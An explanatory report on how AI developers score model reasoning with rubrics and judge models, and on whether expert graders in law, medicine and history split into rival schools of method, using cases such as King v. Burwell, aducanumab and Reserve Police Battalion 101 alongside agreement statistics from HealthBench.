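# Whose reasoning to reward when domain experts split into rival schools

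## What does it mean to reward reasoning, and what is a school?

Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve them partly by scoring what they write. A machine can check a sum or a piece of computer code. Machines can seldom check answers in law, medicine and history this way, and in those fields developers increasingly score the reasoning too, using criteria written by experts or by another model imitating experts. But experts in these fields do not all reason alike. Some judges read a law by the ordinary meaning of its words and others by its purpose, and each group may find the other's arguments irrelevant. If the criteria come from one group, training may teach a model that group's way of reasoning.

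### Scoring answers and scoring steps

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version called GRPO, in which the program subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer's effect on training therefore depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. If every answer in a group earns the same score, the program has no basis for making one more likely than another.

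An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

R = 1 if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is not.

A process reward depends on the reasoning. If an answer has K steps and step k earns the score r_k, then

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts outcome and process rewards into one framework. An outcome reward gives zero to every step before the last, while a process reward gives a score at the end of each step. Adding the step scores is the simplest way to combine them, but some systems use other methods. The term "process reward" also covers a score for a whole answer if the criteria concern how the writer reached it.

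The idea of rewarding reasoning developed in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on primary-school word problems, then counted wrong final answers and correct answers reached through a faulty step. Models trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for models trained on human-written steps. But 19.8% of the answer-trained models' correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step, against 11.4% for the step-trained models. One model, working out how many face masks a man uses in two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

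*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) extended this to harder problems with far more labels. People gave 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions, marking each step positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model (a model that predicts the score a grader would give). For each test problem, the reward model scored many candidate solutions by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, then picked the one with the highest score. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems, a higher share than for a reward model trained on final answers.

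In both projects, whether a step was right hardly depended on who was judging it. Uesato and colleagues gave their graders a reference solution and defined a major mistake as a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They also threw out the work of graders who often disagreed with the others, along with problems that graders had flagged as ambiguous, about 20% of the data in all. This filtering is sensible for school arithmetic, but on a panel of lawyers it could remove the judgments of a minority school.

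### From mathematics to fields without an answer key

The case for scoring steps is in one way stronger outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome rewards where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process rewards otherwise. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of an AI that advises on business decisions. A developer could train it on the eventual returns from its decisions, or train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Ought favoured the second approach, partly because long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research offer no outcomes to train on. The developer must still choose which supervisor to use, a question that hardly arises with word problems.

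Labelling every step by hand is expensive, and most developers who work without an answer key now use rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. A judge model, which is a language model standing in for the human grader, reads the answer and applies the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* shows the arithmetic. For each question Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer, each with a weight w_j. The judge model decides whether the answer meets criterion j (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

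R = (w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

In these experiments, an "essential" criterion had a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula is the same as the outcome reward. On a benchmark of medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training in which the judge model gave each answer a mark out of ten. In that version, the judge received the criteria but assigned the overall mark itself, so a model weighed the reasons instead of a formula.

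*EvoRS* (2026) describes how rubrics have since moved from broad principles to criteria for a single task or question, which some systems now rewrite during training. But Yang and colleagues point out that the standards in reward models, rubrics and judge models still derive from human preferences, annotations or expert criteria.

A rubric can be an outcome reward, a process reward or a mixture. In a legal rubric, the criterion "Concludes that the claim fails" rewards an outcome, while "Starts from the ordinary meaning of the statute" rewards a way of reasoning that not every lawyer would award points for.

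### No vehicles in the park

An example from legal philosophy illustrates the difference. In a 1958 article, the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He wrote that the rule plainly forbids cars but might not forbid bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, because words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller did not think words settled the core at all. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined that some local patriots wanted to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens thought it an eyesore and invoked the rule.

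A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, might reason as follows: a truck that runs is a vehicle, the rule makes no exception for memorials, so the truck must stay out. A purposivist goes by what the rule is for. It is there to keep the park quiet or to protect people out walking, a truck on a pedestal threatens neither, so the truck may come in. They need not disagree about any fact. The purposivist can grant that people call this thing a vehicle, and the textualist can grant that it will never run anyone over. They disagree about whether those points settle the matter. (The labels simplify the history: Hart was mainly answering writers who thought legal rules indeterminate, and accepted that judges look beyond the words in the penumbra.)

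Here the two methods lead to opposite results, so even an outcome reward favors one of them once somebody writes "barred" or "permitted" in the answer key. A small change to the facts removes that conflict. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, observes that on one plausible understanding a thing that cannot move is not a vehicle. Schauer calls this debatable, since people do speak of a "disabled vehicle", but a truck with its moving parts removed or welded in place could reasonably count as a non-vehicle. If the town had done that to its truck, both methods would permit the memorial, the textualist's because it is no longer a vehicle and the purposivist's, as before, because it makes no noise and endangers nobody.

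With "permitted" in the answer key, both opinions earn the same outcome reward, and training favors neither method. Under a process reward, the result depends on who wrote the criteria. The textualist opinion scores higher if the rubric gives points for examining the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", and the purposivist opinion scores higher if it gives them for identifying the danger that the rule guards against. A rubric could reward both, but somebody has to decide how many points each kind of argument deserves.

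Ordinary cases work the same way. Hart and Fuller agreed that the rule keeps out a noisy car, so their results alone don't distinguish them. But Hart thought the word "vehicle" was enough to show that the rule applied, while Fuller thought the case looked easy only because everyone already knows roughly what the rule is for.

Judge models show a similar gap between verdicts and reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compare two sets of advertising slogans. Both chose the set that a human expert preferred. o3's reasons covered three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's covered none and instead favored the emojis and layout. The researchers then trained judge models with a reward that multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with none of the expert's reasons earns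 nothing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when models compared two answers, 20 to 30% of their correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics.

In both papers, "flawed" means a poor match with what a human annotator wrote. In one example from the second paper, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model called both answers factually correct and preferred the one that set out several connected causes. The human annotator called the other answer inaccurate for blaming mainly the weakness of Louis XVI, so the paper presents the model's critique as objectively wrong. But historians argue about how much weight a king's character deserves beside taxes and social structure. The measure catches lazy judging, as with the emojis, but it would also penalise a judge model that reasoned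 competently by another school's method.

### What makes a school, and what does not

In this report, a school is a group of experts who share a method, meaning a view of what counts as a reason and how much weight it carries. Agreement about results is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to the same school. Two purposivists can disagree about the truck if one of them thinks the rule also protects the look of the park, while a textualist and a purposivist can both allow the welded truck. A school doesn't need a name or a membership list, as long as its members weigh reasons alike from one case to the next.

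Much disagreement between graders has nothing to do with schools. Some of it comes from mistakes, as when a tired grader overlooks the sentence saying that the truck cannot move. Judge models make mistakes too, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which small changes in a rubric's wording shifted the models' verdicts. Some disagreement comes from missing information, as when one grader knows that the town has removed the engine and another does not. Graders also differ in strictness. One may give every opinion two points less than a colleague does, though both rank the opinions in the same order.

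Experts who differ in method still disagree after a second reading and a full briefing, and the difference can reverse how they rank the answers. The New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) is a very clear example. A man had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. As Schauer notes, the majority and the dissent both read the plain words of the statute as giving him the property. They disagreed about whether the plain words should decide the case.

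How a reward designer can fix a disagreement between graders depends on its cause. If graders make slips, adding more graders helps because random errors tend to cancel out. If they lack information, better case files help, and if some are stricter than others, rescaling each grader's marks helps. None of these remedies resolves a disagreement between a textualist and a purposivist, and averaging their marks produces a compromise that neither may recognise as good reasoning.

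### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how far graders agree as a single number. Raw agreement is the share of items that two graders mark the same way. It flatters graders who give one mark most of the time, since they will often coincide by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each grader kept the same overall rate of acceptance but handed out the marks at random. Suppose two graders each accept or reject 100 reasoning steps (the figures are invented):

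| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| **A rejects** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 steps, so p_o = 0.70. By chance they would both accept 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the steps and both reject 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so p_e = 0.625. That makes κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20. A κ of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so their agreement is not far above chance.

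Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but starts from disagreement. Its formula is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two graders and with missing marks, and it can count a gap between 2 and 8 as worse than one between 7 and 8. For marks on a numerical scale, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers. One version measures absolute agreement, which falls if one grader always marks two points lower than the others, while another measures consistency and ignores such a constant gap.

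None of these numbers is enough to identify a school. In the table, each grader accepts 75 steps, so the 30 disagreements don't come from one grader being stricter overall. They could be random slips, or A may have rejected 15 steps because they appeal to purpose and B another 15 because they go no further than the dictionary definition. Kappa is 0.20 in both cases. The ICC can't separate these cases either, because with one mark per grader for each answer, differences of method and carelessness both fall into the leftover variation.

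Distinguishing slips from differences of method takes more data. If the same graders mark the same steps some weeks later, the slips will mostly fall in different places, while differences of method will recur in the same ones. Researchers can also ask graders about their method beforehand and compute agreement separately within each camp and between camps. If textualists agree well with textualists and purposivists with purposivists, and agreement is low only between the two camps, then method explains the disagreement much better than noise does.

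## What do rival schools in law, medicine and history disagree about?

Agreement figures can show that experts fall into camps, but finding out what divides them requires reading their reasoning. In law, medicine and history, the source of the disagreement is often a single step in an argument, which one expert considers the best reason in it and another considers irrelevant or wrong.

### Text and purpose in *King v. Burwell*

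The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, gave tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". An exchange is a marketplace for insurance plans. If a state didn't set one up, the federal government had to run one there. By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had their own, according to Justia's summary of *King v. Burwell* (2015). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that people who used the federal exchanges could also get the credits.

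Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the text. The law required the federal government to set up "such Exchange" where a state did not act. Roberts took this to suggest that state and federal exchanges were equivalent, and he concluded that the phrase about the State was ambiguous. He then considered how the law was designed to work. Insurers had to accept sick customers at the ordinary price, most people had to buy insurance or make a payment, and the credits made the insurance affordable. Without the credits, many people would be exempt from the duty to buy, healthy people would stay away and premiums would climb. One study he cited predicted that premiums would rise by 47% and enrolment would fall by 70%. He thought it implausible that Congress had meant this to happen, so he read the phrase as covering federal exchanges too.

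Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that last step. He wrote that the predictions, if right, would show only that the scheme had a flaw. He argued mostly from the wording of the law. The federal government is not a state, and the phrase appears seven times in provisions that mention the tax credits, so it is unlikely to be a drafting error. Congress had also written a clause that treats territories as states for certain purposes, but no such clause for the federal government.

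The disputed step is therefore roughly that the insurance markets would collapse without the credits, so Congress must have meant people in every state to have them. A purposivist grader would give this step high marks, but a textualist would mark it down, however accurate the forecast, because it addresses policy rather than what the words mean. Scalia's critics were equally severe. Dorf on Law's *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"* (2015) faulted him for giving no weight to what Congress was trying to accomplish. Yet Roberts conceded that the arguments from plain meaning were strong, so the two sides differed less over how the phrase reads than over how much that should count.

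In the lecture *Are We All Textualists Now?*, Kovner (2026), a federal judge who once clerked for Scalia, sets out the legal scholar John Manning's explanation of how textualists and purposivists differ. Textualists look for evidence of how a reasonable person would use the words in the circumstances, while purposivists look for evidence of how a reasonable person would deal with the problem behind the law. Textualists distrust the purposivist approach because statutes are compromises, and a legislator whose vote was needed may have insisted on a limit that hinders the main goal. Both schools claim to serve the legislature, but *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) explains that they disagree about how judges can best do so.

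### An old constitution and a new consensus

Constitutional lawyers have a related disagreement. Originalists hold that the words of a constitution keep the meaning they had at adoption. Living constitutionalists think the meaning of those words, or at least their application, can develop as society changes.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state could execute a man for a murder he committed at 17. The Eighth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, counted 30 states that did not allow the death penalty for offenders under 18. He treated the count as evidence of society's "evolving standards of decency", a test from earlier cases, and the majority held such executions unconstitutional.

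An originalist would mark down an answer that infers what the amendment forbids from what most states now reject. An originalist would look instead to the practice of 1791, when the common law in theory allowed a death sentence for anyone over seven. Justice John Paul Stevens used the same historical fact to argue against freezing the amendment's meaning. The justices also disputed how to count the states. Scalia, in dissent, left out the 12 states with no death penalty, reasoning that they had expressed no view on a special exemption for the young. The remaining 18 states that exempted the young were a minority of the states with the death penalty. A grader could not check the criterion "counts the states correctly" without first deciding which states belong in the count.

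Constitutional interpretation also has more than two schools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Constitutional Interpretation* (2018) lists textualism, original meaning, precedent, pragmatism, moral reasoning, national identity, structure and historical practice as common approaches.

### Textualists against textualists

Textualists can disagree about a result, just as two purposivists could about the truck in the park. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether an employer breaks that rule by firing someone for being gay or transgender. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a textualist, wrote for a six-justice majority that it does. He applied a causal test, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose an employer has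 two employees who are attracted to men, one a man and one a woman, and fires only the man. If he had been a woman, he would have kept his job, so the employer fired him because of sex. Gorsuch thought it did not matter that few people in 1964 would have expected this result.

Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented, although Koppelman (2020) counts both as textualists of the same kind as Gorsuch. Alito asked what the words had conveyed to reasonable people in 1964 and compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship under a textualist flag. Kavanaugh accused Gorsuch of confusing literal meaning with ordinary meaning. He gave the familiar example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which literally covers a baby stroller, though no good judge would apply it to one. He also imagined an employer who has to dismiss two of four people, a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian.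 An employer hostile to women dismisses the two women, while one hostile to gay people dismisses the gay man and the lesbian. Kavanaugh argued that these are different kinds of discrimination in ordinary speech.

OnLabor's *Commentary Round Up Bostock v Clayton County* quotes the legal scholar William Eskridge, who described *Bostock* as a debate among three textualist approaches. Politics didn't predict the result either. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argued that textualism, usually associated with conservatives, justified the decision more clearly than purposivism did, yet the four liberal justices joined Gorsuch's opinion.

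All three opinions could earn points under a criterion such as "relies on the ordinary meaning of the statute". A narrower criterion, such as "defines each key term and then combines the definitions", would favor Gorsuch and penalize Kavanaugh, who considers that procedure an error. Textualism may therefore be several schools, and a reward designer who recruits "textualist" graders has not yet chosen among them.

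### Several methods in one judgment

German legal education treats methods of interpretation less as rival schools. Courts draw on four canons, or standard kinds of argument. Ringe (2026) defines them in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, drawing on the work of the jurist Karl Larenz. Grammatical interpretation is based on the meaning of the words in general or specialised usage. Systematic interpretation is based on a provision's context and its fit with other provisions. Historical interpretation is based on what the legislator intended. Objective-teleological interpretation is based on the structure of the subject area and underlying legal principles, without relying on the legislator's intention.

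In one of Ringe's examples, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided that a leave law in the state of Bremen covered postal workers. The court cited the law's wording, which covered public administrations operating in Bremen, and the parliamentary deliberations, where speakers had stressed that the law was for all employees in the state's territory. An American textualist might accept the first argument and reject the second, although both support the same reading here.

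In another example, a court interpreting section 37 of the electoral law quoted the word "redetermination" from section 46 only for comparison, which makes the argument systematic. The sentence before the quotation shows this, but the sentence containing it looks like a grammatical argument by itself. A judge model that scores steps one at a time would put the argument in the wrong category if it saw only that sentence.

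Using several canons does not remove conflict. Ringe notes long-standing agreement that there is no consensus on their exact definitions. The historical and objective-teleological canons can also support opposite readings, because the historical canon depends on the legislator's intention, which the objective-teleological canon leaves out.

### Trials, mechanisms and Alzheimer's disease

Doctors can observe whether patients recover, but they disagree about what to infer before the evidence is complete. One school, associated with evidence-based medicine, gives most weight to randomised trials that measure what patients care about, such as memory or survival. The other gives substantial weight to mechanism, meaning how a disease works in the body and how a treatment interferes with it.

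Medical experts disagreed about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It clears amyloid, a protein that forms deposits in patients' brains and that many researchers think helps to cause the disease. Of two large trials, one found slower mental decline at the highest dose and the other did not. In November 2020, none of the 11 outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted to accept the favorable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid, under a procedure that allows approval based on a biological measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

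The disputed step is the inference that reducing amyloid slows decline. A grader who reasons from mechanism would credit it if the causal account were well supported. A grader who reasons from trials would mark it down, because the two trials had measured decline directly and produced conflicting results, and because other treatments that seemed biologically sound have failed in trials. In 2022 a trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, found a modest slowing of decline. Supporters of the amyloid account took this as confirmation, while sceptics replied that the difference was too small for many patients to notice.

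In psychotherapy the disagreement goes further, because the method is itself the treatment. In the 1965 film *Three Approaches to Psychotherapy*, three prominent therapists each interviewed the same recently divorced woman, Gloria. She told Carl Rogers that she had lied to her young daughter about sleeping with men and asked him whether the truth would harm the girl. Rogers reflected her feelings back to her and tried to help her find her own answer instead of giving her one. Albert Ellis, who founded a form of therapy that challenges irrational beliefs, told her that she was treating possible rejection by men as a catastrophe, disputed that belief and proposed exercises to try outside the session.

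Declining to give advice was right by Rogers's method, since he thought people change when they come to trust their own judgment, but by Ellis's method it was a missed chance to identify and correct a harmful belief. Psychotherapists already have rubrics that favour one school's approach on such points. Researchers use the Cognitive Therapy Scale to check whether therapists deliver cognitive therapy competently, and therapists earn marks on it for setting an agenda and assigning homework. Rogers did neither with Gloria. A low score would be a fair judgment of whether he practised cognitive therapy, but it would mislead a developer who used the scale to measure good therapy in general.

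### The same records, read differently

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. In 1942 and 1943 its members shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland and put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Before the first massacre, in the village of Józefów, their commander told the older men that they could step out if they did not feel up to the task, and about a dozen did. West German prosecutors interrogated many of the unit's surviving members in the 1960s, and two American scholars later based books on the transcripts.

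Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), explained the killing of Jews by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, mainly by pressure to conform, deference to authority, career concerns and growing brutality. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that the men killed because they shared a hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany and because they thought the killing was just. Neither historian belonged to a formal school, but they weighed the same testimony by different rules. Goldhagen discounted any statement that tended to excuse the speaker unless another source confirmed it. Browning assessed such statements case by case, comparing them with other testimony.

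When a former policeman told prosecutors that he had taken part because he did not want to look like a coward, Browning could use the statement, with caution, as evidence of peer pressure. Goldhagen's rule excluded it, since a suspect has every reason to deny hatred. Browning objected that the rule removed most of the testimony that could have contradicted Goldhagen's thesis. The rule guards against a real danger, that historians will accept killers' self-serving explanations of their crimes. But Browning's objection is serious, because a test that excludes most contrary evidence is unlikely to show that a thesis is wrong.

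The dispute over *Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, was about numbers. The book used statistical records to argue that slave farming in the American South was profitable and about 35% more efficient than family farming in the North. It also calculated an average of 0.7 whippings per field hand per year from a Louisiana planter's record of punishments, and argued that planters relied on rewards as well as force. The social historian Herbert Gutman replied in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that the same record showed a whipping on the plantation every four or five days.

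Both figures can describe the same list of about 160 whippings over nearly two years. Historians disagree about whether a low average per person shows that violence played a limited role. A quantitative historian might credit that inference as a disciplined use of evidence that others had treated as anecdote. Gutman faulted it because a whipping threatened everyone who saw or heard of it, and the average per person doesn't measure that threat.

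Other objections didn't depend on which school the critic belonged to. Gutman also argued that Fogel and Engerman had the number of people on the plantation wrong, a question to check against the records. Some of the most damaging criticism came from fellow economic historians. Gavin Wright, for example, argued that an exceptional year for cotton had inflated the South's apparent efficiency. A grader who shared Fogel and Engerman's method could accept that criticism without changing schools. But the wider suspicion of counting has lasted. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich report in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) that scholars in those fields have often seen computational methods as giving up nuance for scale.

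### Outcomes and authorities

Medicine offers the best chance to test a method by its results, because researchers can follow patients and count how often predictions based on mechanism come true. But the test is not wholly neutral, since someone has to choose which outcome to measure. A cognitive therapist may look for fewer symptoms, while a follower of Carl Rogers may look for whether the patient relies more on her own judgment.

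In law, events can confirm a forecast without confirming a method of interpretation. If premiums had risen by exactly 47%, Scalia could still have said that the increase showed how large the statute's flaw was. Historians cannot rerun the past, but new documents can refute particular claims, and historians sometimes find a rough comparison. Browning pointed to a few men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion but had not grown up in German political culture. They did not seem to behave differently from the other men, but the evidence about them is thin.

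The fields differ even more in whether anyone can impose a method. In law, legislatures can tell judges how to interpret statutes. In 2003, in response to a purposivist ruling by the state's highest court, Connecticut's legislature passed a law that bars judges from looking beyond the text when its meaning is plain and not absurd. Under Australia's federal Acts Interpretation Act, courts must instead prefer the reading that best achieves a law's purpose. A developer building a legal model for either place would have an official reason to favor one school. The US Supreme Court has no such instruction for federal statutes in general, and its justices do not treat one another's interpretive methods as binding.

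Medical regulators have partial authority. The FDA decides what evidence is enough to put a drug on the market, as it did with aducanumab, but doctors keep much of their discretion. In history, journals and universities can favor a method, but no institution can rule that Browning's treatment of testimony is correct.

### Are the schools real?

Many practitioners would reject the labels used so far. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, notes that judges use many of the same interpretive tools whatever their theory. In surveys, many American psychotherapists describe themselves as eclectic or integrative. Among historians, Browning thought ideology had some relevance, and Gutman was willing to use quantitative evidence.

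Kovner gives good evidence that Supreme Court justices mix textualism with reasoning from a law's purpose. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the justices had to decide whether any one of three kinds of criminal record barred a drug offender from a lighter sentence, or only all three together. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, chose the stricter reading, partly because it separated serious offenders from less serious ones. Gorsuch, in dissent, emphasised that the law was a major reform and that his reading would help far more people. Each accused the other of relying on purpose, and neither described their own reasoning that way. Kovner finds similar reasoning, often called "context", in opinions joined by justices across the political spectrum, including one that Scalia joined in a 2015 deportation case. Kovner still regards textualism as dominant, because nearly every such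 opinion starts with the text.

Scholars may also identify schools on poor evidence. They have long called courts in Central and Eastern Europe formalist, meaning that the courts stick to legal wording and procedure and ignore purpose and fairness. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, observe that much of the support for this view is anecdotal. They had legal experts label 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts, and the results challenged that view. What counts as formalist also varies by country. An appeal to the legislator's intention can count as formalist in Germany, while American researchers usually class it as non-formalist.

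The objection weakens the case for sorting experts by what they call themselves, or for assuming that a textualist grader will credit only textual arguments. It gives less reason to think that differences of method disappear. Koref and colleagues describe a party who has 15 days to appeal and files on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital. In one opinion, a judge can discuss the wording of the deadline, its purpose and the unfairness of enforcing it, but must still either dismiss the appeal or hear it. Counting the arguments would not reveal the judge's method, because one decisive principle can outweigh many passing references to the text.

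An eclectic expert therefore still has a method if they tend to favor the same kinds of reason when reasons conflict. An expert who shows no consistent pattern belongs to no school in the sense used here, and their disagreements with other graders will look nearly random.

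## When experts grade AI answers, do they split by school or by chance?

Experts who grade AI answers often disagree, in both law and medicine. We don't yet know how much of the disagreement follows the split between schools, because the main grading studies did not compare several graders from one school with several from another. The studies do measure the size of the disagreement, and they have found causes unrelated to schools.

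### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing AI models. A judge model marks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. To check the judge model, OpenAI also had physicians mark a sample of answers, recording only whether each answer met each criterion. The physicians often disagreed with each other. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to several causes, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialism, risk tolerance and communication style.

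Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to work out how much each cause contributes. They analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. If they had marked at random at that rate, two of them would have disagreed on about 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, so a rough chance-corrected score, calculated like kappa, is 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. This means the physicians agreed more than chance would predict, but far from perfectly.

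Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in the marks into parts, using a model of this form:

mark = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual.

The physician effect is how far one physician's share of "met" marks lies above or below the average. The criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to meet. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation and criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The physicians' 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of six to seven percentage points in their acceptance rates. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

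### Why 2.4% does not rule out schools

It is tempting to conclude that if physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation, it hardly matters which physicians do the grading. But the 2.4% measures strictness and nothing else. Suppose that half the answers recommend a drug because of how it works in the body and half because of trial results, and that the criterion is "gives good reasons for its recommendation". The two schools might accept these shares of the answers (the figures are invented):

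| | Answers arguing from mechanism | Answers arguing from trials | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians who trust trials** | 60% | 94% | 77% |
| **Physicians who trust mechanism** | 94% | 60% | 77% |

Every physician accepts 77% of the answers overall, so the physician effect is exactly zero. But the two schools' acceptance rates differ by 34 percentage points on each kind of answer, and a model trained on one school's grades would learn to argue differently from a model trained on the other's.

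Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of the physician depends on what they are marking. An interaction can be large in practice but look small in a table of variances. Each cell above lies 17 points from the average, so the interaction accounts for 0.17² / (0.77 × 0.23), or about 16% of the variation. Most of the rest is unavoidable with yes-or-no marks. HealthBench's 81.8% residual is several times larger than 16%, so it could include a division this deep.

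Borgohain and Mariathas briefly examined one such interaction and report that when they let physicians differ in how they treated particular criteria, the criterion's share of the variation fell by half and the residual did not change. This may be the paper's most important result for the question of schools. Half of 15.8% is about 8%, so physicians' differing treatment of particular criteria seems to matter roughly three times as much as their overall strictness. Those differences could come partly from schools and partly from personal habit, as when one physician expects an answer to include three follow-up questions and a colleague is content with one. The analysis can't distinguish the two because it doesn't group the physicians by method.

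A school might also favor certain answers whatever the criterion, and that effect would fall into the residual along with much else. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors have proposed names for the parts. "Level noise" is a difference in strictness, and "occasion noise" is the difference between one judge's verdicts on different days. "Pattern noise" is a judge's own way of responding to particular cases, and a school is pattern noise that several people share.

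Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as a combination of pattern noise and occasion noise. It must also contain real differences between answers that both physicians saw alike, because their model has no term for the individual answer. They could not separate these parts, since no physician marked the same case twice and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Slips may be a large part of the residual. The paper cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. When they had first judged the cells abnormal but not cancerous, they repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time.

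The data are also limited because the 34 criteria are "consensus criteria", which physicians had already agreed were worth applying. A trial-minded physician and a mechanism-minded one may well agree on whether an answer refers an emergency to hospital. They are more likely to disagree about whether a rubric should reward explaining how a drug works, but such disagreements were settled, or the criterion was dropped, before the grading began.

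Other evidence suggests that physicians' own answers can differ considerably from what physicians put in a rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical test with 30 expert-written criteria for each case. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians marked the answers, which met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. Rival schools need not be the reason, since busy doctors write short answers, a list of 30 criteria rewards thorough ones, and most of the physicians in the exercise were still residents. But the gap shows how much an answer's score depends on who writes the criteria.

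### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

The clearest cause of disagreement in HealthBench is missing information. Before the grading, a separate group of physicians had classified many of the conversations by their kind of uncertainty. In some, the user had left out facts or phrased the question ambiguously, so a follow-up question could have helped. In others, the medicine itself was unsettled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 of these cases:

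| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Unsettled medicine multiplied them by 1.01, which is to say that it made no difference.

This result is some evidence against schools. If physicians were split over trials and mechanism, they would probably disagree more where the evidence is incomplete, as it was for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. But the criteria may have hidden such a split. On an unsettled question, physicians may be grading whether the answer acknowledges the uncertainty, and those from rival schools can agree that it does while disagreeing about what the patient should take. Consistent with this, the criteria on hedging produced the least disagreement of the seven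 groups in HealthBench, at 19.2%, while those on asking for context produced the most, at 30.0%.

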